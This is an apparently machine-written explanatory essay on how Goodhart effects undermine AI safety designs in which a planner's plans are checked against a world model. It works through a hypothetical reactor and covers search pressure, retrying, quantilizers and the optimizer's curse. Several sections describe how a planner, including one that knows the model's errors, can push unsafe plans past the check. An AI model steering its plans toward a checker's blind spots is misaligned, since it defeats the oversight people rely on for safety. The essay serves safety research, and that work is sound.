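# Regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial Goodhart effects when plans are checked against a world model

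## How a plan is checked against a world model

Several proposals for making powerful AI safe divide the work between two systems. A planner proposes plans and ranks them by its own objective. A separate world model, which is a mathematical description, predicts what would happen under each plan, and only plans with acceptable predictions are carried out. This design is attractive because people don't have to understand or trust the planner, as long as they can trust the predictions. Predicted safety is a proxy, a measurable substitute for the real safety people care about. Proxies tend to become unreliable once they are used for selection, a pattern known as Goodhart's law.

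### The parts of the check

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named this family of proposals and gave it a general form, with three components besides the AI system. The world model describes how the system's outputs affect the outside world. The safety specification defines precisely, in the world model's terms, which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier checks the AI system or one of its outputs, such as a plan, by producing evidence, ideally a formal proof, that it meets the specification according to the world model.

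A verifier needs a world model because most safety requirements concern outcomes. Without one, it can prove claims only about an AI system's inputs and outputs, such as "this program never sends a valve command above 80%". To prove that nobody gets hurt, it also needs a description of what happens when the valve opens or closes.

Dalrymple and colleagues also accept weaker evidence than a proof, either an upper bound on the probability of violating the specification or an estimate that converges on such a bound as computing time grows. All of these guarantees are relative to the world model.

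### One plan in a chemical plant

An imaginary chemical plant has a single reactor tank. A planner writes schedules for the next 24 hours that set how fast to feed in raw material, how much to heat the tank, and how far to open the cooling-water valve. It ranks the schedules by tonnes of product. The safety specification requires only that the tank's pressure stay below 10 bar throughout the 24 hours.

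The planner proposes raising the feed by a fifth and opening the cooling valve a little further to compensate. The world model starts from the tank's current temperature, pressure and contents. For each minute, it calculates how much heat the reaction releases, how much the cooling water removes and how much gas forms, and uses these to calculate the pressure. To guarantee a limit on the pressure, the verifier has to cover every starting condition and water temperature that the model allows, not just one simulated run, because gauges have errors and tomorrow's water temperature isn't known exactly. It returns an upper bound of 9.2 bar on the peak pressure. This is below the limit of 10 bar, so the schedule passes and the valves start to move.

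Now suppose the cooling pipes have scale inside them, but the model's equations describe clean pipes. Less heat leaves the tank than the model predicts, and the pressure climbs to 10.4 bar. The proof is correct, but it covers only a tank with clean pipes.

The specification can also fail, if 10 bar is the wrong limit. Dalrymple and colleagues raise Goodhart's law in connection with the specification, because a formal stand-in for "harm" may match people's judgements in normal situations but stop matching them once a system optimises against it. To keep the two problems separate, we can assume that the tank really does become dangerous at 10 bar, so that any failure lies with the world model.

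### False passes and false alarms

Write $p(x)$ for the real peak pressure under schedule $x$, and $\hat p(x)$ for the upper bound that the check gives. A schedule passes if $\hat p(x) < 10$ and is safe if $p(x) < 10$. There are four combinations:

| Schedule | Predicted peak (bar) | Real peak (bar) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.8 | 8.6 | passes, and is safe |
| B | 9.2 | 10.4 | false pass |
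| C | 10.3 | 9.7 | false alarm |
| D | 11.0 | 11.3 | fails, and is unsafe |

A false pass is a plan that passes the check but would be unsafe if carried out. A false alarm is a plan that fails the check but would have been safe. The model is wrong about all four schedules. It underestimates the pressure for both B and D, but only the error for B does harm. The model predicted that B would stay 0.8 bar below the limit, but the prediction was 1.2 bar too low, so the actual pressure would be 0.4 bar above the limit.

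The guarantee is that any plan that passes is safe, so only a false pass breaks it. Rejecting schedule C leaves the guarantee intact, and the plant only loses some product, provided that rejecting a plan is itself safe. This isn't automatic in a reactor, because a reaction that gives off heat continues to do so while the planner looks for another plan. The plant therefore needs a fallback, such as cutting the feed and opening the cooling valve fully. Dalrymple and colleagues include a fallback in their sketch of a self-driving car, where a backup system keeps to a smaller core specification whenever the car leaves the conditions that its model covers.

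Since the two errors have such different consequences, it makes sense to build a model that errs on the side of false alarms. A sound overapproximation is a model that allows for everything that could really happen, and perhaps for more. In the plant, it might allow for any thickness of scale that the pipes could hold. If the model always includes the real course of the pressure, and every course it includes stays below 10 bar, then the real pressure does too. This rules out false passes, however the planner picked its schedule.

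A model that allows for more possibilities raises more false alarms, rejecting schedules that are in fact safe. A model that allows for every possibility is sound but passes no schedules, so the plant makes no product. The plant's operator therefore always has a reason to remove possibilities from the model so that more schedules pass, assuming each time that the removed possibility won't occur. The definition of guaranteed safe AI leaves room for this, because its world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification but should overapproximate those effects only "if feasible".

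### Levels of world model

How feasible it is depends on the kind of model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much safety each would give if it worked:

- Level 0: no world model. Assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and in the way the AI system is built.
- Level 1: a black-box simulator, for instance a neural network trained on the plant's old logs.
- Level 2: a machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models. People can test it by asking whether it gives enough credence to particular models that humans wrote, such as those in the scientific literature.
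- Level 3: one or more probabilistic causal models, possibly drafted with machine learning, that human experts have audited in full.
- Level 4: models of real phenomena with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws. A sound abstraction drops detail but never rules out something that the physics permits.
- Level 5: no world model, because the specification must hold in every possible world.

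Any of the first three kinds of model could leave out the scaled pipes. A simulator trained on logs from a clean plant has no data on them, and Dalrymple and colleagues warn that many learned models are confidently wrong in new situations. Engineers who audit a Level 3 model might not think of scale. At Level 4 the proof would fail unless the model accounted for scale, but the computation is immense, and the guarantee no longer holds if a plan takes the system outside the domain where the physical theory is accurate.

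A single system can mix levels. The plant's owner might use verified physics for the tank wall and a much looser model for the night shift. For people, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a nondeterministic model, which lists a set of things an operator might do without assigning them probabilities. The specification has to hold for each of them. This is another use of overapproximation, here for the part of the plant that is hardest to predict.

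Verifiers can also be ranked, from those that give no quantitative guarantee to those that produce a proof short enough for a person to read. A better verifier removes mistakes in the reasoning from the model to the verdict, but it doesn't correct for what the model leaves out, such as scale in the pipes.

One objection is that the world is too complicated for any model to be accurate enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can represent its own uncertainty, which the check can then take into account, and that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This last reply seems insufficient. It shows that an accurate model could exist, but the most obvious place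 for one is inside the planner rather than in the check. A planner with a better model of the plant than the one used in the check could tell where the check goes wrong.

### Programmes in 2026

Dalrymple later directed a programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public research funder, that set out to build the whole arrangement. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) called the checking system a "gatekeeper" and aimed to demonstrate one in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid. Teams of people would audit the mathematical models, because everything else would depend on them.

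ARIA (2025) explained in November 2025 that it had since stopped the programme's machine-learning part because Dalrymple now expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive in frontier models by default. In May 2026 the programme's new director, Ammann, set out a revised plan in *Safeguarded AI*. The plan moves the £18 million once meant for machine learning into tools for modelling and proof, and Ammann adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, gives a total budget of £59 million. It reports that the agency dropped a planned second call for projects on physical systems and is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove software and hardware secure. Industrial process control, the imaginary plant's field, remains on Ammann's list of possible applications, but the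 programme is due to end in 2027.

The world model will matter at least as much when proofs become easier to produce. Ammann expects that as proof search scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", so people will have to examine these most closely. One such assumption is that the pipes are clean.

The other large effort is the non-profit LawZero. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the 2024 framework, launched it in June 2025. In September 2026, LawZero announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars in funding from the governments of Canada and Germany (LawZero, 2026). The money will pay for an office in Berlin and dedicated computing in Canada (Riehl, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*).

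*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes LawZero's statistical version of the check. It uses a predictor trained towards the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a starting set of beliefs and a body of data. As a guardrail, the predictor estimates how likely a candidate action is to cause a specified harm. If the log-odds of harm from acting exceed those from abstaining by more than a set threshold, the system withholds its output, and a safe fallback can take over. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents this guardrail as a way to monitor other companies' frontier systems and block harmful actions.

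Bengio and colleagues also prove their safety bound only relative to the posterior, which may differ from the truth, and they put honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power out of scope. In the plant, such a mistake lets schedule B through. Their theorem instead addresses the worry that the predictor might acquire hidden goals. They argue that serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that nothing in the training coordinates them. But a planner could supply some of that coordination from outside. Even if errors are scattered at random over thousands of schedules, a planner that picks one schedule is not sampling those errors at random. LawZero does not claim to have covered this case, and leaves the safety of larger agentic systems built on the predictor to further research.

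### Goodhart's law and its four effects

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it to control something. People have since applied the idea to school tests, police statistics and much else, and it has become rather vague. In December 2017 Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher, posted an essay arguing that the law covers at least four mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) worked these out more formally in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*.

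The set-up has a regulator, which is any actor, not necessarily a government body, that wants something and can influence a system. The regulator cares about a goal $G$ but cannot observe it, so it acts on a metric $M$ and permits only states where $M$ reaches a threshold $c$. Some cases also include an agent with its own goals.

The plant fits this closely. The states are schedules. The goal is the real safety margin, $G(x) = 10 - p(x)$, and the metric is the predicted safety margin, $M(x) = 10 - \hat p(x)$. The regulator is whoever relies on the check, perhaps the owner or a safety inspector, and permits any schedule with a predicted margin above zero. A false pass is a schedule with $M(x) > 0$ and $G(x) \le 0$. The agent, if there is one, is the planner.

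The plant differs in one way from the simplest version of Manheim and Garrabrant's model, in which the regulator does all the selecting. In the plant, the regulator only decides which schedules are permitted, and the planner then chooses among those by tonnes of product, a quantity that appears in neither $G$ nor $M$.

Translated to checked plans, the four effects are:

- Regressional: selecting for a high proxy value also selects for errors that raise it.
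- Extremal: selection reaches plans unlike those on which the proxy was known to work.
- Causal: acting on the world breaks the link between the proxy and what it stood for.
- Adversarial: an agent with a different goal makes the proxy and what it stood for come apart.

Any of these effects can produce a false pass, and the result looks the same in the control room, where a gauge reads 10.4 when the prediction was 9.2. Two questions help to tell the effects apart. The first is whether the effect grows as the planner searches harder, going through more schedules and selecting more strictly among them. The second is whether the effect requires the planner to represent the world model's errors, which means holding information, explicit or learned, about which plans the model misjudges and using it to choose. A planner with no concept of scale can still choose schedule B because B makes a lot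 of product, while another planner might choose B because similar schedules have wrongly passed the check before.

Limiting the search gives some protection against failures that grow with search. Other failures depend on the planner representing the world model's errors. For these, it might be enough to deny the planner access to the world model and the record of its mistakes, without limiting the search.

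## How search puts pressure on the check

A planner can search for the plan with the highest predicted safety, or it can treat the check as a pass mark and rank the passing plans by its own objective. The chemical plant's planner does the second, ranking passing plans by tonnes of product. The choice affects which of the world model's errors a search tends to find.

### A score to maximise or a mark to pass

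If the planner instead looked for the lowest predicted pressure, it could choose a schedule because the tank really stays cool or because the model underestimates the pressure. The score doesn't distinguish between the two, and even random noise in the predictions makes the winning schedule's predicted peak too low on average. The search also has no natural stopping point, since even after it finds a schedule with a predicted peak of 5 bar, one with a predicted peak of 4 bar would score better.

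With a pass mark, schedules at 8.8 and 9.2 bar both pass, and the planner gains nothing by finding one at 7. Dalrymple and colleagues apply this idea in their definition of a safety specification, which rules out an unbounded evaluation of the state of the world. They reason that it should be possible to satisfy a specification completely, which relieves the optimisation pressure on it.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives exact formulas for two designs in which a language model writes many candidate answers and an imperfect verifier accepts or scores them. If the system submits a random accepted answer, the share of wrong answers among its submissions stays the same however many candidates it draws. If it submits the answer with the top score, that share approaches the error rate at the very top of the score range as the number of candidates grows. Iyengar treats which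 share is lower as an empirical question.

In the plant, the schedules with the lowest predicted pressures might feed in almost nothing and really be safe, or they might be ones for which an equation breaks down and returns an absurdly low number. So a pass mark doesn't always let through fewer unsafe plans than maximising the score would. Its advantage is that drawing more candidates doesn't change the error rate, as long as the choice among the passing plans is random.

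A planner, however, picks the schedule with the most product rather than a random one, and faster feeding raises both the tonnage and the pressure. The most productive schedules that pass are therefore likely to sit just under the limit, where a small underestimate of the pressure is enough to let an unsafe schedule pass. Bounding the specification removes the incentive to improve the safety score, but the planner's own objective still pushes schedules toward the limit. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a specification may have to be highly accurate when the system it governs is a strong planner.

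### The best of N passing plans

The size of this remaining pressure depends on how the planner's objective relates to danger. The proposal distribution is the probability that the planner comes up with each plan before any selection. Suppose that a share $\varepsilon = 0.001$ of the proposed plans that pass the check are false passes.

Dalrymple and colleagues give one way to bound a plan's risk. If the world model has at most a probability $e$ of being wrong at each of $n$ steps, a plan that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-e)^n$. With 24 hourly steps and an error probability of 1 in 24,000 per hour, the risk for the whole schedule is at most about 0.1%. But if engineers estimated the hourly error probability from typical schedules, the 0.1% figure also describes a typical schedule, while the planner is looking for an unusual one.

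Now let the planner draw $N$ independent passing schedules and carry out the one it ranks highest.

If the ranking is unrelated to danger, the winner is no more likely to be a false pass than any other draw, so the risk stays at 0.1% for every $N$. A planner that ranked schedules by how few valve movements they need might be close to this case.

At the other extreme, the planner scores every false pass above every safe plan and therefore picks a false pass whenever the draws include one. All $N$ draws are safe with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, so the risk is $1-(1-\varepsilon)^N$.

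Most real objectives will fall in between. Suppose that the hottest-running 1% of passing schedules also make the most product, and that 5% of these schedules are false passes and make up half of all false passes. Suppose also that within this group, tonnage is unrelated to danger. Iyengar's formula for top-score selection works for any score, including tonnage, and gives the middle column below.

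| Passing plans drawn ($N$) | Objective unrelated to danger | Hot schedules make more product | Every false pass beats every safe plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 3.2% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 5.0% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 5.0% | 99.995% |

The middle column levels off at 5% because a large enough search always picks a plan from the hot group, and 5% of the plans in that group are unsafe. Search can also help. If every safe plan were worth more to the planner than any false pass, the winner would be unsafe only if every draw were unsafe. With two draws, the probability of that is one in a million.

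In all of these cases the planner's only information is how much product each schedule makes and whether it passes the check, not where the model is wrong. The risk grows because the schedules that make the most product tend to be the dangerous ones, and the check misses a few of them. Search therefore puts pressure on the check whenever the objective conflicts with safety.

### The ceiling for any selection rule

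The last column is also the highest probability of returning a false pass that any selection rule can have with $N$ independent draws from this distribution. A rule that picks one of the $N$ plans can return a false pass only if at least one of them is a false pass, which happens with probability $1-(1-\varepsilon)^N$. This limit holds even if the plan is chosen by an adversary who knows all of the world model's errors, because the adversary has nothing unsafe to pick when all the draws are safe.

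When the conflict is total, knowing the errors adds no further risk, because the product-maximising planner already does as much damage as a saboteur with the same draws. Knowledge matters more when the objective is only loosely related to danger. At $N = 1{,}000$, a planner that aimed at the errors could raise the risk from 0.1% to 63% in the first case and from 5% to 63% in the middle case.

If the draws aren't independent, the chance that at least one of $N$ draws is a false pass is still at most $N\varepsilon$, a slightly weaker ceiling, because the probability that any of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their probabilities. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) gives a related result on how closely selection can imitate a target distribution. It constructs targets that no selection algorithm can match to within a small tolerance without a minimum number of draws, which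 grows in inverse proportion to the tolerance.

Running the check many times on each plan might lower $\varepsilon$. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) gives a bound for a system that makes up to $M$ selection decisions, including rejections. If each run wrongly accepts a bad candidate with probability at most 1/3, a majority vote over $18\log(M/\delta)$ runs per decision keeps the chance of any wrong acceptance below $\delta$. For 10,000 decisions and a 1% risk, 249 runs are enough.

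This works only if each run makes new, independent errors after the candidate is fixed. A world model that leaves out the scale in the pipes makes the same error every time, predicting 9.2 bar for schedule B on all 249 runs. Using several different checkers helps only to the extent that their errors differ. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, were each marked correct by at least six of eight language models acting as judges.

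### Measuring search strength

The number of draws is a rough measure of how hard a planner searches. A more general measure is how far selection moves the chosen plan away from a typical draw from the proposal distribution. I'll call this search strength.

 

The usual measure of this pressure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To calculate it, we take the logarithm of the factor by which selection makes each plan more likely, then average these logarithms over the plans the planner chooses. With no selection, every factor is 1, so the divergence is zero.

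Many papers had given the divergence for the best of $n$ draws as exactly $\log n - (n-1)/n$. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, proved that this is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, there are two equally likely outcomes, and one is better. Even choosing the better outcome every time only doubles its probability, so the divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or about 0.7, however many draws the system makes. The formula is close to exact when there are so many possible plans that the same one rarely comes up twice.

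If this holds for the plant, the search strength is about 3.6 for 100 draws, 5.9 for 1,000 and 8.2 for 10,000, so each tenfold increase in draws adds only about 2.3. The risk in the last column of the table grows much faster, from 9.5% to 99.995% over the same range.

The risk also depends on what the planner selects for, not just on how strongly it searches. Choosing the best of 1,000 schedules by number of valve movements moves the planner as far from a typical draw as choosing by tonnage does, yet the risk could be 0.1% in one case and 63% in the other. A limit on search strength therefore limits the worst-case risk but does not determine the actual risk.

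### Redrawing around the winners

The ceiling assumes a fixed proposal distribution. A planner can exceed it with the same number of draws only by changing what it proposes, and it can do this without representing any of the model's errors.

A planner can search in rounds. It draws 100 schedules that pass the check, keeps the most productive, draws 100 passing variations on it, and repeats. Variations on a hot schedule are mostly hot too, so the share of false passes can rise from round to round. Suppose the share is 0.1% in the first round, 1% in the second and 10% in the third. If false passes always make more product than safe schedules, the most productive schedule in the third round is unsafe with probability $1-0.9^{100}$, or 99.997%. If the planner had instead drawn all 300 passing schedules from the original distribution, the risk would have been at most 26% under any selection rule.

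How quickly the share rises in a real system, if it rises at all, has to be measured by experiment. If the model happens to predict the hottest passing schedules well, the search will settle on safe plans.

This planner can be hard to distinguish from one that represents the model's errors. After many rounds, its proposals may cluster exactly where the model underestimates the pressure, and an engineer who knew the real pressures could use the cluster to locate the error. But the planner uses only tonnages and pass marks, so it would search the same way if the model were right about every schedule in the cluster.

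### Retrying after a rejection

A planner can also simply try again whenever the check rejects a plan. Suppose that safe plans pass 90% of the time and unsafe plans 1% of the time. If half of the proposals are unsafe, the share of accepted plans that are unsafe is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.01}{0.5 \times 0.01 + 0.5 \times 0.9} \approx 1.1\%.$$

If 99% of the proposals are unsafe, the same calculation gives 52%. The check is identical in both cases.

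Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, states the general rule that a check multiplies the odds that a plan is good by the ratio of the two pass rates, here 0.9/0.01 = 90. Odds of 1 to 1 become 90 to 1, while odds of 1 to 99 become 90 to 99. So $\varepsilon$ depends on the planner as well as the check, and a plant that measured it with one planner can't assume the same figure for another.

Retrying matters because a poor planner gets few plans through on any single attempt. If the plant uses its fallback whenever it has no accepted schedule, the chance that it carries out an unsafe one on a given day depends on how many attempts it allows:

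| Attempts allowed per day | Half of proposals unsafe | 99% of proposals unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 1.1% | 45% |
| Unlimited | 1.1% | 52% |

With one attempt, the bad planner is only twice as dangerous as the better one, because the plant spends 98% of its days on the fallback. With unlimited attempts, the bad planner is almost 50 times as dangerous as the better one.

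The same thing happens with a single planner if some days are harder than others. Suppose 90% of days are ordinary, with half of the proposals unsafe, and 10% are hard, with 99% unsafe. If the planner gets one attempt per day, hard days produce very few accepted schedules, and 1.3% of all accepted schedules are unsafe. If it can retry until a schedule passes, every day produces an accepted schedule, and 6.2% of them are unsafe. Retrying changes the mix of proposals that reach the check, even though the planner learns nothing. A schedule that passes right after ten rejections probably comes from a hard day and has a 33% chance of being unsafe.

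Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in computer programs. They had language models make 200 attempts at each task in HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and used its unit tests as the check. A much larger set of hidden tests showed which passing programs were correct. The share of wrong programs among those that passed rose with the number of attempts allowed, even though each attempt was independent. The models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, which left the hard tasks, where a passing program was more likely to be wrong. The rise was steep for some models and gradual for others, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference.

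They then gave each correct program a value of 1 and each false pass a penalty. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the comparison, even when computing was free. With a high enough penalty, it was best to make no attempts. A burst tank costs far more than four days of product, so the plant should probably turn to its fallback after very few rejections.

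*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same trend for mathematical reasoning. It proves that for problems on which about one attempt in $N$ passes, the expected share of false positives rises strictly with $N$. Human experts who re-marked a sample of passing answers also found more errors among those that had taken more attempts. Language models used as judges underestimated the number of errors.

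### Choosing at random from the best plans

A planner might make search less dangerous by choosing a good plan instead of the very best one. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formalised this idea in a 2016 paper on "quantilizers". A quantilizer ranks the plans in a base distribution by its objective and chooses at random from the top fraction $q$. With $q = 1$ it picks a typical plan, and as $q$ shrinks towards zero it becomes a maximiser.

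The bound on its risk takes only a few lines to derive. Let $\gamma(x)$ be the probability of plan $x$ under the base distribution, which here covers only plans that pass the check. Plans in the best fraction $q$ have a total probability of $q$, so to choose among them the quantilizer divides their probabilities by $q$. All other plans get zero. (A plan that straddles the cut-off gets something in between.) The probability $Q(x)$ that it chooses plan $x$ therefore satisfies

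$$Q(x) \le \frac{\gamma(x)}{q}.$$

Adding this up over all the false passes gives

$$\Pr(\text{false pass}) = \sum_{x\ \text{false}} Q(x) \le \frac{1}{q}\sum_{x\ \text{false}} \gamma(x) = \frac{\varepsilon}{q}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the risk is at most 1% when choosing from the best tenth and at most 10% when choosing from the best hundredth. At $q = 0.001$ the bound reaches 100%, so it no longer limits the risk.

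The argument holds for any objective, even one that conflicts completely with safety or ranks plans by how badly the model misjudges them, as long as the final plan is chosen at random from the best fraction.

The bound also holds when the planner has only a sample of plans. Among $N$ passing draws, an average of $\varepsilon N$ are false passes. Even if all of these rank in the best $qN$, they make up at most $\varepsilon/q$ of that group on average. A planner that draws 10,000 passing schedules and chooses at random from the best 1,000 therefore has a risk of at most 1%, whereas taking the single best could have a risk of 99.995%.

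The same reasoning applies when harms differ in size. *New paper* (2015), MIRI's summary of Taylor's work, states that choosing from the top 10% causes at most 10 times the expected harm of following the base distribution, and choosing from the top 1% at most 100 times. No other strategy with the same limit on expected harm scores higher on the objective.

### What the bound costs

However, a quantilizer gives up the best plans. Suppose the tonnage of passing schedules follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 tonnes and a standard deviation of 5. The best of 10,000 schedules makes about 119 tonnes. A random choice from the best tenth averages 109, and from the best hundredth 113. Choosing from the best tenth therefore loses about 10 tonnes but cuts the worst-case risk from near certainty to 1%, which seems worthwhile.

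The situation looks much worse for tasks where good plans are rare. The factor $1/q$ limits how much more likely any plan can become, including a safe and brilliant one. If only 1 passing plan in 10,000 works, $q$ must be 0.0002 or less for the planner to find such a plan half the time. To keep the risk at 1% with that $q$, false passes must be no more common than 2 in a million. In general, an even chance of success with a guaranteed risk of at most 1% requires false passes to be at least 50 times rarer than plans that work. This condition is hardest to meet when nearly all plans fail, which is also when a powerful planner is most valuable.

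Quantilizers have also had mixed results in practice. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested them on three simulated tasks: driving a car up a hill, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing video pinball. Each task had a flawed proxy for the real score, such as one that rewarded the hopping robot for leaning forward. Systems trained to maximise the proxy got high proxy scores and low real scores in all three tasks. Quantilizers, which imitated the human demonstrations that scored best on the proxy, did better than these maximisers. But they clearly beat plain imitation of all the demonstrations only in the hopping task, and only with $q = 0.01$. On the other two tasks they did somewhat worse than plain imitation.

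Carey also shows that the guarantee holds if there is a limit to how much benefit the objective can miss in any plan. If there is no limit, the base distribution might do well on average only because its hidden benefits balance its hidden harms, and a quantilizer could keep the harms while losing the benefits. This problem doesn't arise when measuring only the probability of a false pass, because safe plans can't offset a plan that causes an explosion.

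Even that probability becomes a problem with repeated use. If the risk is 1% per day and the days are independent, the chance of at least one unsafe schedule in a year is 97%. Some dangers also arise only from combinations, such as two schedules that are harmless alone but leave a dangerous residue when one follows the other. Choosing from the best tenth separately on each day can make such a pair up to 100 times as likely as under the base distribution. Choosing from the best tenth of two-day plans limits this to 10 times, but the planner must then commit to both days at once.

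Finally, the bound's usefulness depends on the base distribution. If the planner supplies its own proposals and redraws them around those that score best, $\varepsilon$ rises and so does the bound. The owner could instead fix the distribution in advance, for instance by fitting it to schedules written by human operators. That would keep $\varepsilon$ stable, but the planner could then never choose a schedule that has zero probability under the fitted distribution, even if the schedule was good.

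## Regressional effects: overestimating the safety of the chosen plan

Limiting a planner's search caps how often it picks a plan that wrongly passes the check, but it doesn't correct the world model's prediction for the chosen plan. Even random errors make that prediction too optimistic on average. The size of the overestimate depends on how hard the planner searches and how widely the errors vary.

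### Predicted and real margins

Let $V$ be a schedule's real safety margin and $X$ the world model's error, so that the predicted margin is

$$U = V + X.$$

When $X$ is positive, the model underestimates the pressure. Suppose that across the planner's proposals, $V$ and $X$ are independent and normally distributed (each follows a bell curve), $V$ with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma_V^2$ and $X$ with mean zero and variance $\sigma_X^2$. Independence means that the model is as accurate for dangerous schedules as for safe ones.

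How large a real margin should we expect when the prediction is $u$? Let

$$k = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_X^2}.$$

The covariance of $V - kU$ with $U$ is $\sigma_V^2 - k(\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_X^2) = 0$. For jointly normal variables, zero covariance implies independence, so learning $U$ leaves the expected value of $V - kU$ at $\mu - k\mu$. Therefore

$$E[V \mid U = u] = \mu + k(u - \mu).$$

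If the errors vary as much as the real margins do, $k$ is 1/2, and half of any predicted advantage over the average schedule is error.

Suppose the real peak pressures of the plant's proposed schedules average 10 bar, so half of the schedules are unsafe, and that $V$ and $X$ both have a standard deviation of 1 bar. For now, the planner draws $N$ schedules and takes the one with the highest predicted margin.

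| Schedules drawn ($N$) | Predicted margin of the winner (bar) | Real margin of the winner (bar) | Chance that the winner is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 9% |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 0.01% |

The overestimate grows slowly with more search. Going from 100 draws to 10,000 adds less than 1 bar, because the highest of $N$ normal draws grows roughly as $\sqrt{2\log N}$. The chosen plan still gets safer as $N$ grows, and in this example its chance of being unsafe is exactly $1/(N+1)$. All of this happens even if the planner has no information about the errors.

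This is why Garrabrant calls the regressional effect the most benign of the four. The schedule with the highest prediction is still the best choice, even though it will do worse than predicted. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the effect isn't really Goodhart's law. Height is an imperfect guide to basketball ability, but very tall people are still better players on average, so selecting for height hasn't made it a worse guide.

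That seems right if the prediction only has to rank the plans. But a guarantee depends on the predicted level, which selection inflates. Suppose the owner sees that the winner of 100 draws has a predicted margin of 3.5 bar and uses up 3 bar of it by feeding in material faster. The schedule still passes, with a predicted peak of about 9.5 bar. But the real margin before the change averages only 1.8 bar, so the real peak averages 11.2 bar.

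### Error rates on average and for every plan

Selection can undermine a probabilistic guarantee in the same way. For a schedule of 100 hourly steps with an error probability of $e = 0.001$ per step, the $(1-e)^n$ bound from Dalrymple and colleagues gives a probability of safety of at least 90%.

Now suppose engineers measured the 0.001 error rate on typical valve settings, and the planner can choose among ten settings each hour. The model is wrong about each setting independently with probability 0.001, and a misjudged setting always looks better than the correctly judged ones. The planner then picks a misjudged setting with probability $1 - 0.999^{10}$, or about 1%. With $e = 0.01$, the bound falls from 90% to 37%.

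The formula is correct, but the engineers put the wrong number into it. They needed the probability that the model misjudges the setting the planner chooses. They could also have used the probability that the model misjudges at least one of the ten settings, which no selection rule can raise.

An error rate averaged over plans is therefore much weaker than a bound that holds for every plan, because a small average error is compatible with a few huge ones. If $X(x) \le b$ for every schedule $x$, then $V(x) \ge U(x) - b$ for every schedule, including the chosen one, no matter how the planner chose it. A sound overapproximation is the case $b = 0$, where the model never overestimates safety.

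A bound that holds for a single plan is easy to mistake for one that covers every plan. With normal errors of 1 bar, an engineer can deduct 1.6 bar from the prediction for one schedule, fixed in advance, and be 95% confident that the real margin is at least what remains. But if the engineer does this for 10,000 schedules, about 500 of the bounds will be false, and a search tends to find those schedules. Being 95% confident in all 10,000 bounds at once requires deducting 4.4 bar. The winner in the table would still have a lower bound of 1 bar, so the correction leaves a usable margin when the errors are normal and the list of schedules is fixed. A planner that can write any schedule needs a bound from another source, such as a physical limit on how fast the pressure can change.

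Ordinary testing tends to measure average performance. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) points this out for reward models, learned systems that score a language model's answers. If the system picks the best-scoring of 64 answers, nearly half of the winners come from the top 1% of scores. A flaw confined to that 1% can determine which answer is chosen while barely changing the reward model's average accuracy.

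### The optimizer's curse

The same problem arises in business when a company picks the investment with the highest estimated value. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the company should expect the investment to be worth less than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. With three equally good options and independent normal errors, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average. With ten options, it is too high by 1.54.

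The proof doesn't need normal errors, or even independent ones. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets it out in a few lines. Let $w$ be the option with the highest estimate and $b$ the option that is really best. Then

$$U_w - V_w \;\ge\; U_w - V_b \;\ge\; U_b - V_b.$$

The first inequality holds because $b$ is at least as good as $w$, and the second because $w$ has the highest estimate. Which option is really best doesn't depend on the errors, so the right-hand side averages zero. The overestimate on the left therefore averages zero or more.

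The curse is weaker when the options differ a lot, because errors then rarely change which one is chosen. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) put the average disappointment at 0.54 standard deviations (the original paper gave 0.22) for three options whose real values are one standard deviation apart. When the values are three standard deviations apart, the average disappointment is 0.07.

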